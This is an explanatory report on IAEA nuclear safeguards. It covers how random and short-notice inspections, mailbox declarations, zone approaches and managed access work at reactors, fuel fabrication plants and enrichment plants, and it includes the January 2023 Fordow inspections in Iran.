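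In the early 1990s specialists disagreed about how much a random schedule could achieve. Canty and Avenhaus (1991), whose work Sanborn and Lu summarise, studied a site such as a spent-fuel pond where inspectors could visit at the start of any month but only four times a year. They gave each of the 495 possible schedules a probability and showed that the average time to detection could be shorter than with visits at fixed intervals.

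A year later, Sanborn reached a very different conclusion about the same case by dropping Canty and Avenhaus's assumption that the violator must choose the date of the theft before the year begins. Sanborn showed that, for a wide class of random schedules, the inspector could not improve on the average detection time of periodic visits. Sanborn's approach is more realistic because a State can watch inspectors come and go. It can wait for a visit and remove the fuel the next day, and a random schedule will sometimes leave a long gap before the next visit.

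The answer also depends on the inspectorate's aim. Sanborn and Lu report that if the aim is to detect a theft within the timeliness goal, the best strategy is to divide the year into periods of that length, three months for spent fuel, and give each the same fixed chance of an inspection at its end. This resembles the quarterly draw for the twelve imagined reactors. A violator then risks an inspection every quarter, even if most quarters pass without one.

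However, an inspection that can happen only at the end of a quarter has a predictable date. To catch violations that a State can undo before the inspectors arrive, such as borrowing, the IAEA also has to randomise the date. For theft of spent fuel, random inspections let the IAEA make fewer visits while keeping an inspection possible in every quarter, though they don't detect theft any sooner than the same number of regular inspections.

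### What watches the fuel between visits

A year might pass without an inspection, so the IAEA needs other ways to know that the fuel is still there. It aims for what it calls continuity of knowledge. Once an item has been measured, seals and cameras should show whether anyone has moved or replaced it, so that inspectors don't have to measure it again.

Seals work best where fuel stays in place for years, as in a dry store, which holds spent fuel in heavy casks. The IAEA prefers to attach them to large fixed parts of the building, which are hard to change. Fitting a seal may require drilling into a container and reviewing its safety certificate. Cameras suit a working cooling pond, where operators move fuel often and a seal would get in the way.

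When a camera stores its pictures on site, the IAEA cannot see evidence of a theft until an inspector collects them. This delay mattered less when inspectors visited every three months, but with random visits it could reach a year, well beyond the timeliness goal for spent fuel. Remote monitoring, in which equipment sends its data to IAEA headquarters, removes most of that delay. The IAEA began to operate some systems this way in 1998, and by 2022 it had access to more than 1,790 data streams from 32 States. Remote monitoring also reduces the need for interim visits to service cameras, which was much of their purpose in the 1980s.

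A camera's view is sometimes blocked. The IAEA describes a spent-fuel store where the operator built more ponds while spent fuel remained in the existing ones. Workers put up a temporary wall so that monitoring could continue, but a crane near the wall blocked the camera. The IAEA had to check by eye, against the design drawings, that nobody had opened a new route for moving fuel. After the construction, the IAEA fitted a wider lens. An inspectorate that relies on cameras therefore needs spare staff for visits prompted by repairs and construction. These visits are not random, because the operator knows what prompted them and can expect them.

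Moving spent fuel from ponds to dry storage used to take a lot of inspectors' time. In one State, which the IAEA does not name, inspectors had to be present throughout every transfer. If the equipment broke down, they either returned to the office or stayed on standby for days or weeks. The IAEA replaced this continuous presence with cameras, remote monitoring and unannounced inspections. The operator reported each planned transfer, and any late change, through an electronic mailbox, so inspectors could turn up during any transfer without attending them all. This saved everyone involved a good deal of effort.

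The mailbox and the cameras cover only declared fuel. For undeclared activities the IAEA relies on the broader conclusion, which a State can lose. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the agency was unable to draw the conclusion that year for one State where it had done so before. The IAEA can then no longer assume that the State has no hidden reprocessing plant, and the argument for infrequent visits depends on that assumption. It would presumably have to go back towards quarterly checks of spent fuel, so it cannot cut its inspection staff to the minimum that a random scheme needs when no State has lost the conclusion.

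### What Japan and Finland report

National reports give an idea of the scale of inspections, but not of a particular reactor's odds of being inspected. The figures for Finland come from two annual reports by its nuclear safety authority, STUK, both titled *Implementing nuclear non-proliferation in Finland*. Okko (2015) covers 2014, and Peri (2022) covers 2021.

| | Japan | Finland |
|---|---|---|
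| Integrated safeguards | From September 2004; all facilities by January 2011 | State-level approach since 2008 |
| What inspectors have to cover | 116 facilities and 195 other locations (end of 2017) | Two nuclear power plants, a research reactor and about a dozen minor holders (2014) |
| International inspections | More IAEA field verification than any other country | About 25 inspection days a year (2014); "at a normal level" (2021) |
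| National inspections | Mostly together with the IAEA, some without it | Usually 40 inspections and 60 days a year, but significantly more days in 2014 because of a survey at a planned spent-fuel repository; 41 inspections and 71 days (2021) |

None of these figures is a selection rate. Finland's 25 days cover all routine inspections, not just random ones, by both the IAEA and the European Commission, which runs its own safeguards in the European Union.

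They still put an upper limit on the number of random inspections. Finland had four power reactors operating in 2014. In the IAEA's 1985 example, the yearly inventory verification at one light water reactor took 7 to 11 person-days, or 28 to 44 for four reactors. Finland's total for all inspections was lower than that. If both sources count days in the same way, the inventory verifications must have become shorter, and there was time for only a few interim visits.

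Japan's regulator writes that the integrated approaches "actively employ random inspections with short notice". The IAEA and Japan rehearsed these inspections before introducing them and have revised the approaches with experience. The inspection effort at light water reactors fell, but operators and officials now have to be ready at any time. Japan has many reactors, so the IAEA has a large pool to draw from. Finland's reactors are at two sites, Loviisa and Olkiluoto, so the government has only two places to watch for inspectors, but inspectors can cover two reactors and their spent fuel in a single trip.

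### Treating several facilities as one

The IAEA can also save visits by not checking every transfer between facilities. It normally divides a country's nuclear industry into material balance areas, each with its own account, and verifies what passes between them. Under a zone approach, it merges several areas into one. Inspectors then verify the zone's whole stock at the same time, including anything in transit, and ignore movements inside the zone. Checking everything at once also prevents facilities in the zone from borrowing material from each other to hide a shortfall.

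The IAEA tried this in Canada from 1983 to 1987 for unirradiated uranium. The zone ran from the conversion plant, which prepares purified uranium for fuel-making, to the reactors, and contained four bulk plants and many reactors. The IAEA estimated that verifying the flows between them would take 250 to 1,000 person-days a year. The simultaneous inventories took only eight extra inspection days a year.

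That comparison makes the zone look extremely cheap, but the first estimate is wide enough to suggest some caution about how cheap. The trial's practical results are more convincing. For four years, the IAEA carried out effectively simultaneous inventories. When plants could not all stop at once, inspectors covered the gap with temporary "bridging measures", including unannounced inspections. The approach stayed in use in Canada after the trial.

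A South Korean trial in 1989 covered a zone made up of one fuel fabrication plant and the eight reactors it supplied. Its organisers concluded that the zone effectively halved the inspection effort at the fabrication plant. But only two of the reactors had fresh fuel in stock, which made the simultaneous inventory much easier than it might be elsewhere.

In 1987 Petit rejected zones in favor of random selection because he thought simultaneous inspections at many facilities were impractical. The Canadian trial partly answers this objection, although it dealt with uranium far from weapon use. The consultants who met in 1991 considered zones most promising for natural and low-enriched uranium and less so for plutonium plants, which inspectors must visit often anyway. A 1985 proposal would have put a country's spent fuel in a separate zone, so that the IAEA would have had to verify only the total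 stock and not each movement from a reactor pond to a central store.

Zones and random inspections can also work together. All the operators need to know the date of a simultaneous inventory to prepare for it, so a dishonest one could return borrowed material just in time. Random inspections on other dates make borrowing risky. The 1991 Criteria accepted both zones with simultaneous inventories and random inspections to confirm that nobody was borrowing material.

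Between 2008 and 2011 the IAEA introduced site-wide approaches at five sites in Japan, beginning with Tokai, which has a reprocessing plant, several other plants and research laboratories. The others included the fast reactors Monju and Joyo. A site-wide approach would let the IAEA make one random draw for a whole cluster of buildings and decide on arrival which to inspect. Each operator on the site would have to be ready, but the inspectors would travel only once.

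### Reaching a facility without warning

Short-notice inspections depend on having inspectors nearby. The IAEA has had an office in Tokyo since 1984, so an inspector there can reach most Japanese reactors within a day. An inspector from Vienna may need two flights and a long drive to check one cooling pond. The IAEA counts travel and rest as part of its calendar-days in the field, so a single day's work at a remote reactor can use several. Adding a random inspection to a scheduled trip saves travel days, but operators may learn to expect one whenever a team is in the region.

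Travel can reveal a visit in other ways. The State may issue a visa, clear instruments through customs or book a car and an escort before it receives formal notice of the inspection. Anyone involved could warn the operator, and a hotel booking near an isolated reactor would be enough to suggest a visit. The IAEA can limit this risk by sending inspectors to a country for other work and telling them about the random visit only after they arrive. That would also mean more last-minute changes for the inspectors, and the 1991 consultants were already worried about morale.

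Some national laws require a State official to be present at every inspection, though safeguards agreements do not. If the nearest official lives several hours away, inspectors either wait at the gate or give notice. Several States have changed their laws to make unannounced inspections easier. One solution is to let the operator represent the State until the official arrives. In Japan, some of the regulator's regional safety inspectors occasionally stand in as safeguards inspectors at short notice.

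Rare inspections also leave staff out of practice. At one research reactor the IAEA describes, announced inspections are usually more than a year apart, and the national authority goes over the planned work with the reactor's safeguards manager before each one. A 24-hour warning leaves little time for that. The IAEA therefore recommends field trials before unannounced inspections begin and periodic exercises afterwards.

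## Short-notice random inspections at fuel fabrication plants

Spent fuel stays at a reactor for years, but uranium passes through a fuel fabrication plant. The plant receives cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, turns the contents into oxide pellets, loads the pellets into rods, and ships finished fuel assemblies to reactors. According to the IAEA's 2017 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants*, more uranium often enters and leaves such a plant between two yearly inventories than is in process there at any one time.

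An inspector who checks only the stock can miss a diversion. Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 tonnes of uranium, receives 500 tonnes and reports that it shipped 490. It should have 60 tonnes left. Now suppose the State took two tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% (80 kg of uranium-235) and replaced it in the shipped assemblies with undeclared natural uranium. Inspectors would still find 60 tonnes at the end of the year, and the accounts would balance. The operator of the reactor that received the assemblies might notice, but if the reactor is in the same State, the operator could be part of the scheme.

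To catch this, the IAEA has to check the declared receipts and shipments (flow verification) as well as the stock. An inspector could watch every delivery and departure, but at a large plant that would be close to a full-time job. Visits on fixed dates take less effort, but a dishonest operator could make sure that everything on site that day was genuine. Sanborn and Lu report that the 1991 version of the Safeguards Criteria therefore accepted random inspections for verifying flows at fabrication plants.

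### Declaring first, inspecting later

The method dates from 1983, when Brenner suggested it for centrifuge enrichment plants. Gordon and Sanborn worked out the theory a year later. At a fabrication plant it works like this:

1. When a cylinder arrives or the plant finishes a fuel assembly, the operator sends the IAEA a mailbox declaration with the item's identity and uranium content. The operator can add a dated correction later but cannot remove the original entry.
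2. The operator keeps the item on site, where inspectors can reach it, for an agreed minimum period called the residence time.
3. The IAEA chooses inspection dates at random from a set of possible dates. These must be close enough together that every item is on site for at least one of them.
4. Inspectors arrive with little or no warning, read the mailbox and draw a random sample from the items that are still within their residence time.
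5. They measure the sample and compare the results with the declarations. If the two agree, the IAEA can extend the finding to everything the operator declared that year, including items that came and went while no inspector was there.

The last step is valid only if every item is available for selection, the operator declares the contents before knowing which items inspectors will check, and the operator does not alter an item between its selection and its measurement. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) sets out these conditions.

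The declaration has to come first because an operator that could fill it in after the inspectors arrived could give true values on inspection days and false ones on all other days. Every measurement would match, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the rest of the year. With a mailbox, the operator submits Tuesday's declaration without knowing whether anyone will come on Wednesday. To cheat on Tuesday, it has to commit to a false statement that a visit could expose. Accurate declarations on a few inspected days are then evidence about the other days, because the operator faced the same uncertainty on all of them.

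A mailbox that the operator can edit would have the same flaw as a late declaration, because the operator could correct a false entry while the inspectors were still at the gate.

Inspectors are less likely to find an assembly that leaves before its residence time is over, and they have no chance of finding one that leaves before its declaration reaches the mailbox. A State that knew which orders would ship quickly would put its dummy assemblies in those orders. Inspectors' measurements would not cover the assemblies that had gone, however many of the remaining ones they measured.

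The method also covers only what the operator declares. If the operator leaves an arriving cylinder out of the mailbox, it cannot be in the sample. A random visit might still find an undeclared item. Otherwise the IAEA relies on other checks, such as comparing the sender's records with the receiver's.

### An example with 960 assemblies

Suppose a plant works 240 days a year and finishes four assemblies a day, or 960 a year. Each assembly contains 20 kg of uranium-235, so a State would have to replace four of them with dummies to obtain a significant quantity. The operator keeps every assembly for ten working days, so 40 are on site at any time.

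The IAEA divides the year into 24 periods of ten working days, draws six of the periods at random and visits on the last day of each. Every assembly is then on site for exactly one possible inspection date. If the State replaces all four assemblies from a single day with dummies, there is a 25% chance that inspectors will visit while the dummies are on site. If the inspectors measure ten of the 40 assemblies there, they have a 70% chance of picking at least one dummy. The overall chance of detection is 25% × 70%, or about 18%.

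Measuring all 40 assemblies on each visit would raise this only to 25%, because there is no inspection on most of the possible dates. To do better, the IAEA needs more visits or a longer residence time. The table shows the effect of each if inspectors measured a quarter of the assemblies on site.

| Residence time (working days) | Visits a year | Assemblies on site | Chance of a visit while the dummies are there | Overall chance of detection |
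|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 25% | 18% |
| 10 | 12 | 40 | 50% | 35% |
| 20 | 6 | 80 | 50% | 35% |
| 20 | 9 | 80 | 75% | 52% |

Only the last combination reaches the 50% that the Criteria called a medium detection probability. With a residence time of 20 days and twelve visits, inspectors would come in every period. They could then select any assembly, whether or not the dates were random.

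The table also shows that doubling the residence time has almost the same effect as doubling the number of visits. This follows from a formula by Nishimura, of the Japanese company Nuclear Fuel Industries, which Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, applied to a model enrichment plant. If a measurement always reveals a dummy, the formula reduces to:

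P = 1 − [1 − (D/N) × (n/m)]^(m × k)

Here N is the number of items a year, D the number of dummies among them, m the number on site at each visit, n the number inspectors measure and k the number of visits. Because m is proportional to residence time, the exponent depends on residence time multiplied by the number of visits.

Boyer and colleagues looked for combinations of annual visits and residence time that would give a detection probability of at least 50% at their plant. They arrived at 6 visits with a residence time of 32 days, 10 with 20 days, 14 with 14 days and 18 with 11 days. In each case, the number of visits times the residence time in days is about 200. They expected operators to reject the longest residence times and the IAEA to reject the highest number of trips, and thought 10 to 14 visits a year would suit both.

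For the plant with 960 assemblies, ten working days and six visits, Nishimura's formula gives a 22% chance of detection, compared with 18% in the table. The formula gives a slight overestimate because it assumes the State scatters the dummies through the year's production. A State would do better to make them all on one day, so that inspectors have to be there at the right time to find any.

As with the random draw among reactors, these calculations assume that the State cannot tell when the IAEA has used up the year's visits.

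### Two tests in the United States

The IAEA tried short-notice random inspections in 1989 and 1990 at a General Electric plant that made low-enriched uranium fuel. The plant suited a trial because it had an automated accounting system and large flows of material. Inspectors came on random dates with two hours' notice. They measured the uranium hexafluoride coming in and the powder and pellets going out. They could not measure complete fuel assemblies, so they measured individual rods and tried to follow them as workers built them into assemblies.

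The trial did not meet its goal of verifying the whole flow, because the IAEA had not put all the necessary conditions in place. Sanborn and Lu write that one of the missing conditions was a mailbox. Without one, inspectors could arrive at random but had no declarations that the operator had fixed beforehand.

The second trial, at the Westinghouse plant in Columbia, South Carolina, did include a mailbox. It was a desktop computer sealed in an aluminium box, with the keyboard locked inside and openings only for a floppy disk drive and cables. Every working day, plant staff switched the computer on, inserted a disk with the latest data, and faxed the data to Vienna. They reported when cylinders arrived and when the plant started to use them, when assemblies were finished, packed and shipped, and any corrections. Over six months the mailbox recorded about 2,700 entries covering about 1,000 assemblies.

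Between March and August 1993, inspectors made eight visits. Although the method is called short-notice inspection, these visits were unannounced. According to *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1995), a conference paper on the trial, the inspectors came straight from Canada for most visits, because the IAEA has a regional office there. This shortened the journey and presumably made the visits easier to keep secret.

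On arrival, the inspectors unsealed the box, copied the new entries and used a portable computer to work out what should be on site. They asked the plant for its own inventory list and went to the storage areas to count and identify items. They put temporary seals on the selected items because most measurements had to wait until the second or third day, and a dishonest operator could otherwise have swapped an assembly overnight.

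On an average visit, the mailbox listed about 160 assemblies on site, of which about 24 were still within the planned residence time. The inspectors checked the tags on those 24. Of those 24, they tested about three with a gamma-ray detector, which quickly checks that an assembly contains the expected kind of material, and about two with a neutron collar, which fits around an assembly and measures how much uranium-235 it holds.

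Declarations were prompt, with about 80% of the entries for assemblies arriving one day after the event. Another 15% came after three days, mostly because nobody submitted data at weekends. Only about ten assemblies, or 1%, were packed on the day their declaration reached the mailbox, too soon for inspectors to check them.

The residence time was harder to achieve. The plan was seven days until the end of June and four days after that, but the plant could not always wait that long. About 40% of the assemblies were packed within seven days, and about 20% within four. By a rough calculation, eight visits can cover at most about 30% of six months' production with a residence time of seven days, and 17% with four days. If four of the 24 recent assemblies had been dummies, a sample of five would have had a 64% chance of including at least one. Even if the plant had held every assembly for the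 full seven days, the overall chance of detection would have been about 19%.

Fishbone and colleagues accept that the probability may be small, but argue that the method is still a significant improvement on the same number of scheduled visits that leave part of the flow uncovered. This seems right, because an operator that knows the dates can avoid detection altogether. However, the trial tested whether the procedures were practical, which is an easier question than whether they would catch a determined State.

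Even when the operator was honest, the mailbox records, the plant's list and the items in the store did not always agree, because production continued during the inspection, some items were hard to reach, the software had limits and people made data errors. Inspectors had to check source documents and ask the staff to explain the differences. Any inspectorate that uses this method needs time for such work, since a real substitution could at first look like a typing mistake.

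Fishbone and colleagues do not report a monetary cost. The plant had to enter data daily, spend about an hour and a quarter printing the inventory list at each visit, escort inspectors for two or three days, and delay finished fuel. It could fully meet all of these demands except the delay. Inspectors needed about three hours after arriving to identify the assemblies they wanted to verify, excluding visits when they left this until the second day.

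### When material moves irregularly

The example with 960 assemblies assumes that production is steady and that the operator always keeps to the residence time. Real plants fill orders in batches and ship some of them quickly. Before the Westinghouse trial, Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out in *Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)* (1991) that plants might not achieve the residence times the theory requires, and the trial confirmed this. They also noted that inspectors had to consider whether a State could substitute one item for another.

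Some of the 960 assemblies might leave after four working days instead of ten. The IAEA visits only on the last day of each ten-day period, so any of these assemblies finished in the first six days of a period would be gone before inspectors could come. The IAEA could fix this by allowing visits on any working day. With six visits a year, an assembly that stays four days would then have a 10% chance of being on site during at least one visit, compared with 23% for one that stays ten days.

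Averaging these figures would be misleading, because a State could choose which assemblies to replace. If it knows that a certain customer always wants fuel immediately, the relevant figure is 10%. The IAEA could respond by visiting more often, agreeing on a longer wait for those orders, or measuring a larger share of the assemblies that are about to leave.

Lu, Teichmann and Lu calculated such trade-offs in 1993 with realistic data on how long items stay. *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations* (1994) similarly compares several random schemes with the existing inspection strategies, using realistic schedules of receipts and shipments. The Westinghouse records show how long each assembly actually stayed, which is the data such a calculation needs. Past data may not predict future stays, however, because an operator that knew how the IAEA calculated its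 visits could begin to ship faster.

A trial at the ABB Atom plant in Sweden in 1995 and 1996 avoided the residence-time problem by making all material in the plant except scrap and waste available for inspection, including material still in production. The operator declared its plans for the coming week, and inspectors could enter the process area within 30 minutes. They grouped the material by "project", meaning a fixed batch for one customer. Since a batch spends much longer in the plant than a finished assembly spends in the store, inspectors had more time to inspect it.

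This created other problems. The operator could in principle move material from one project to another to hide a shortfall. Inspectors relied mainly on laboratory analysis of samples, and the IAEA lacked the resources to take enough samples for an adequate chance of finding defects. The trial's report nevertheless concluded that the approach was cost-effective and that the operator favoured it. The operator's support is useful evidence, because the method depends on daily or weekly cooperation. The claim that the approach was cost-effective is weaker, because the trial had not shown what an adequate number of samples would cost.

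### How widely the IAEA uses the method

By 2017 the IAEA described short-notice random inspections as typical for verifying receipts at plants that make fuel from depleted, natural or low-enriched uranium. Operators normally report receipts and shipments on the day they happen. The IAEA may also ask for the planned schedule in advance, and it agrees with the operator on a minimum time before the plant uses newly arrived material. It advises designers of new plants to provide enough separate storage for material that is waiting. If a plant has no spare room, each day of waiting can hold up production, so planning the space before construction is cheaper.

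The 46 facilities where the IAEA reported short-notice schemes in 2014 were in thirteen States. Twelve had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and one had an item-specific agreement, which covers only the facilities and material it lists. The IAEA did not divide the 46 by type, so it is unclear how many were fuel fabrication plants. It counted its arrangements for unannounced inspections separately, and some facilities may appear in both counts.

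In 2025 the IAEA told its General Conference that greater use of "improved randomization schemes" was key to effective and efficient safeguards, but didn't say how many facilities had such schemes.

The IAEA can introduce the method only where the State or the operator can meet the practical conditions, and it consults them on this first. It also weighs the fieldwork it would save against the cost of equipment, the burden on the plant and the extra work at headquarters, where staff have to process the declarations every day.

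## Unannounced inspections at uranium enrichment plants

Inspectors at a fuel fabrication plant mainly need to see the material, but at an enrichment plant they also need to see the equipment, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel could also make weapon material if the State rearranged the pipes between them.

In a centrifuge plant, operators attach a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride to a feed station, and the gas flows through cascades, which are groups of centrifuges joined by pipes. Each centrifuge slightly raises the share of uranium-235. The enriched product and the depleted remainder, called tails, flow into separate cylinders at withdrawal stations. The cascades are in large halls, usually apart from the area where the plant stores and weighs cylinders.

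### What inspectors look for

The IAEA is concerned about three violations at such a plant:

- **Undeclared removal.** The State takes uranium that it has declared, for example by falsifying the contents of a product cylinder. Inspectors can look for this outside the halls by weighing cylinders and sampling the contents.
- **Undeclared production.** The operator feeds in uranium that it never declared and collects the low-enriched product in unrecorded cylinders. The accounts still balance, because neither the feed nor the product appears in them.
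- **Higher enrichment than declared.** The operator uses the cascades to make highly enriched uranium.

According to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA aims for a 50% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium within a year, but for "high confidence" of detecting the production of highly enriched uranium within a month.

A rough calculation shows why inspectors need to detect high enrichment quickly. Engineers measure enrichment effort as separative work, in kilograms or tonnes. A plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year does about 2,700 kg of separative work a day. Producing a significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,000 kg of separative work, or about two days at full capacity. Preparing the cascades for this would probably take much longer, and they would then run less efficiently. Inspectors therefore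 have a better chance of catching the preparation than the production.

### Why operators resisted access

Inspectors have to enter the cascade halls to see the pipework. Centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and could help another State build its own enrichment plant. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch engineering firm, copied centrifuge designs that Pakistan then used in its weapons programme. An inspectorate with staff from many countries therefore worried the companies and governments that owned the technology.

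According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disagreements among States and inspectorates delayed a model approach for centrifuge plants by more than a decade, and access to sensitive areas was a particular obstacle.

In November 1980 six States that were developing centrifuges began negotiations with the two inspectorates, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body. The talks, called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, included the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. The United States contributed *Selection of potential IAEA inspection strategies involving cascade access*, which used a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, to examine safeguards strategies with different degrees of access to the cascade halls.

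Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium together under a treaty and tried to negotiate inspection rules as a group, but their positions differed. Walker writes that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would settle the rules for the plant at Almelo on their own. Walker thinks the partnership probably slowed an agreement for Almelo, but that its value for non-proliferation and the approach the talks eventually produced outweighed the delay.

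### The compromise of 1983

The project ended in March 1983 with an approach called limited-frequency unannounced access. Menzel's 1983 account, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, is based on the project's own text and presents this approach as the best way to combine effective safeguards with the protection of sensitive information. Sanborn and Lu describe it as the first randomised inspection scheme formally adopted in safeguards.

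Its main terms appear in the paper by Boyer and colleagues and in Sanborn and Lu:

| | Outside the cascade halls | Inside the cascade halls |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Detect removal of declared uranium | Detect production of highly enriched uranium |
| Average visits a year, for plants up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year | 12 to 15 | 4 to 12 |
| Access | Intermittent routine inspections | Within two hours of a request |

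Inspectors can ask to enter the halls during an announced inspection, or arrive at random without warning. Asking during an announced inspection saves a journey, but the operator knows in advance that inspectors will be on site that day. If inspectors arrive unannounced, the operator has at most two hours' notice before they enter the halls. In both cases, the operator can use the two hours to cover sensitive equipment.

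The number of visits depends on the plant and on how long it would take to modify the cascades to produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The two-hour delay does little harm if the State has to rebuild part of the plant, because two hours would hardly be enough to undo weeks of work on pipes. It matters more if the State only has to disconnect a cylinder and wheel it away.

Suppose a State needs 30 days to modify the cascades, make the material and restore the plant. If the IAEA drew each visit date independently, four random visits a year would give a 29% chance of at least one visit during those 30 days, and twelve would give 64%. Neither schedule would give high confidence by itself. But inspectors may also ask to see the halls during their monthly inspections. Since 1996, they have taken environmental samples, which can contain traces of highly enriched uranium from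 earlier production, so a visit after the violation could still expose it.

At first, only the project's members committed to the whole approach (Laughter 2009, *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*). The IAEA later used it as a model for plants in other countries.

### What inspectors may see

Inspectors go into the halls to confirm that the cascades match the State's declared design. They look for added valves, new feed or withdrawal points, pipes leaving the hall that are not in the drawings, and rearranged process pipes.

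They also measure the enrichment of the gas in the pipes that carry it out of the cascades. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards*, the Hexapartite project called for a "go/no-go" measurement, which gives a pass or fail instead of a precise value. Inspectors can detect high enrichment this way while learning less about how the plant runs. They must be able to follow the pipe by eye from the measurement point back to its cascade, or they could be measuring a pipe that the suspect cascade doesn't use.

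An arrangement that lets inspectors check what they need while hiding what they don't is called managed access. IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers and operators, divides activities in the halls into those the inspector performs, those the inspector may watch, and those the operator should conceal. It suggests several ways of keeping them apart:

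- The operator and the IAEA can agree on inspection routes that pass the pipework but keep the proprietary technology out of sight.
- The operator can put curtains or covers over equipment, but only if keeping inspectors out of that area would not protect the information well enough.
- The most sensitive drawings can stay at the plant, in storage under both IAEA and State seals, so that the IAEA can consult them without taking copies to Vienna.

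When inspectors follow a fixed route, the operator knows what they will not see. The guide therefore recommends few openings into the process area, so that uranium can enter and leave at only a few places. If a pipe has to pass through a space that inspectors can't enter, it should have no valves there, and any access panel should have a sensor that alerts the IAEA if someone opens it. These features are much easier to include in a new plant than to add to an old one.

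### Catching undeclared production

The 1983 approach covered removal of declared uranium and production of highly enriched uranium, but it included no specific measure against making low-enriched uranium from undeclared feed. The governments had disagreed on whether safeguards should address undeclared material, which may help explain the omission.

Such production would be serious because enriching natural uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade. A State with a hidden stock at 5% could therefore enrich it the rest of the way in a fairly small secret plant. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the IAEA was visiting centrifuge plants up to 17 to 21 times a year but had no capability to detect such production. The IAEA had begun to address the problem in earnest only at a meeting in April 2005.

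Operators at some fabrication plants already sent irrevocable declarations to a mailbox, and Boyer and colleagues proposed extending this system to enrichment plants. For every cylinder at a feed or withdrawal station, the operator would declare its identification number, the station, its full and empty weights, its nominal enrichment, and the times at which workers connected and disconnected it. Inspectors would arrive at random and compare these entries with the cylinders attached, and an unlisted cylinder would be evidence of undeclared production.

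An operator could remove such a cylinder within two hours, so the proposal included video cameras at the stations. The IAEA could switch them on when it announced an inspection, to record anyone removing a cylinder before inspectors arrived. It could also run them all the time and compare the number of cylinders recorded with each day's declarations. The recordings might also show unusual maintenance work, a possible sign that the operator was feeding or withdrawing gas by some other route.

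The proposal came with an estimate of how many visits this would take. In its example, a plant with a real capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year understates that capacity by 20% and uses the hidden part to make uranium enriched to 5%. It would produce about 4.08 kg of undeclared uranium-235 a day and need 19 days to reach 75 kg. The operator would stop during the annual inventory verification, which takes 14 days, leaving 351 days on which to cheat. With *r* random inspections, the probability of detection is:

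P = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^*r*

Thirteen inspections are needed to bring this above 50%. The result depends heavily on how much capacity the State hides. The same formula gives these figures for other shares:

| Hidden share of capacity | Days to make 75 kg of uranium-235 | Detection probability with 13 inspections | Inspections needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 76% | 7 |
| 20% | 19 | 51% | 13 |
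| 40% | 10 | 31% | 24 |

A State that hides more capacity finishes its undeclared enrichment sooner, so random visits alone are less likely to catch it. But that State would also find it harder to explain why such a large plant declared so little output. Checking the plant's declared capacity therefore complements random visits, and the IAEA's 2019 guide includes such checks.

The estimate assumes that inspectors always notice an undeclared cylinder if one is attached when the inspection begins. That depends on the cameras working and on the operator having no other way to feed the cascades. The estimate also leaves out continuous recordings, which could reveal cheating on days without an inspection.

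Boyer and colleagues recommended replacing the 11 scheduled interim inspections with 14 random inspections a year, in addition to the inventory verification. Inspectors could visit the cascade halls on the same trips. The team expected the total effort to stay about the same or rise slightly. The operator would have to report daily, but would have to hold its cylinders for only 14 days instead of a nominal 30.

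By 2019 the IAEA had developed measures against undeclared cylinders and stations and added instruments that measure the flow and enrichment of gas in the pipes. It also said that combining a mailbox with random or unannounced inspections could meet the same verification requirements in fewer inspection days.

According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, inspectors usually carry out interim inspections at enrichment plants every month. They also make unannounced inspections at random several times a year, either in addition to the monthly inspections or instead of them.

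### Fordow, January 2023

The best-documented recent example of an unannounced inspection finding something comes from Iran, which did not take part in the Hexapartite project. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and major powers banned enrichment at Fordow, an Iranian plant inside a mountain, but Iran breached many of the agreement's limits after the United States left it in 2018. Bloomberg's *UN Started Stricter Checks After Iran Hiked Nuclear Enrichment* (2023) reported that unannounced inspections at Fordow followed Iran's decision in November 2022 to produce highly enriched uranium there.

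The sequence of events below comes from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), a two-page report to its Board and the UN Security Council:

- In November 2022, Iran declared that it could run two cascades, each with 166 advanced centrifuges, as one connected set. On 22 November inspectors confirmed that the set was enriching uranium from 5% to 60%.
- On 25 November, the IAEA told Iran that it intended to inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.
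- On 16 January 2023, inspectors made an unannounced visit. Iran later said that it changed the connection between the cascades after that visit, on the same day.
- On 21 January, inspectors returned unannounced and found the cascades connected in a way that was "substantially different" from the declared one. The plant was still using 5% feed to produce 60% uranium.
- On 23 January, the IAEA wrote to Iran that it should have declared the change before making it, and asked for an updated design declaration.
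- On 25 January, Iran provided the declaration, and inspectors checked the plant's design.

Bloomberg dates the discovery to 16 January, but according to the IAEA, the earlier visit and the change took place on that date. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted that the IAEA did not say publicly what the new connection was.

The IAEA said the undeclared change was inconsistent with Iran's obligations under its safeguards agreement and undermined the agency's ability to adjust its inspections, which it plans around how the plant is supposed to operate. The complaint was about a failure to give notice, a lesser charge than diverting material. But an unreported connection could matter a great deal, because one of the two cascades had modified pipework that let Iran change its configuration more easily, and faster changes give inspectors less time to notice.

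The case shows that inspectors can recognise a change in the pipework on a surprise visit, and that a State may act soon after inspectors leave. If Iran gave the right date, the change was five days old when inspectors found it. An announced visit on 21 January might also have found it, but Iran would have had time to restore the declared connection first. There is no public evidence that Iran would have done so, or that it was trying to hide the change rather than simply failing to report it.

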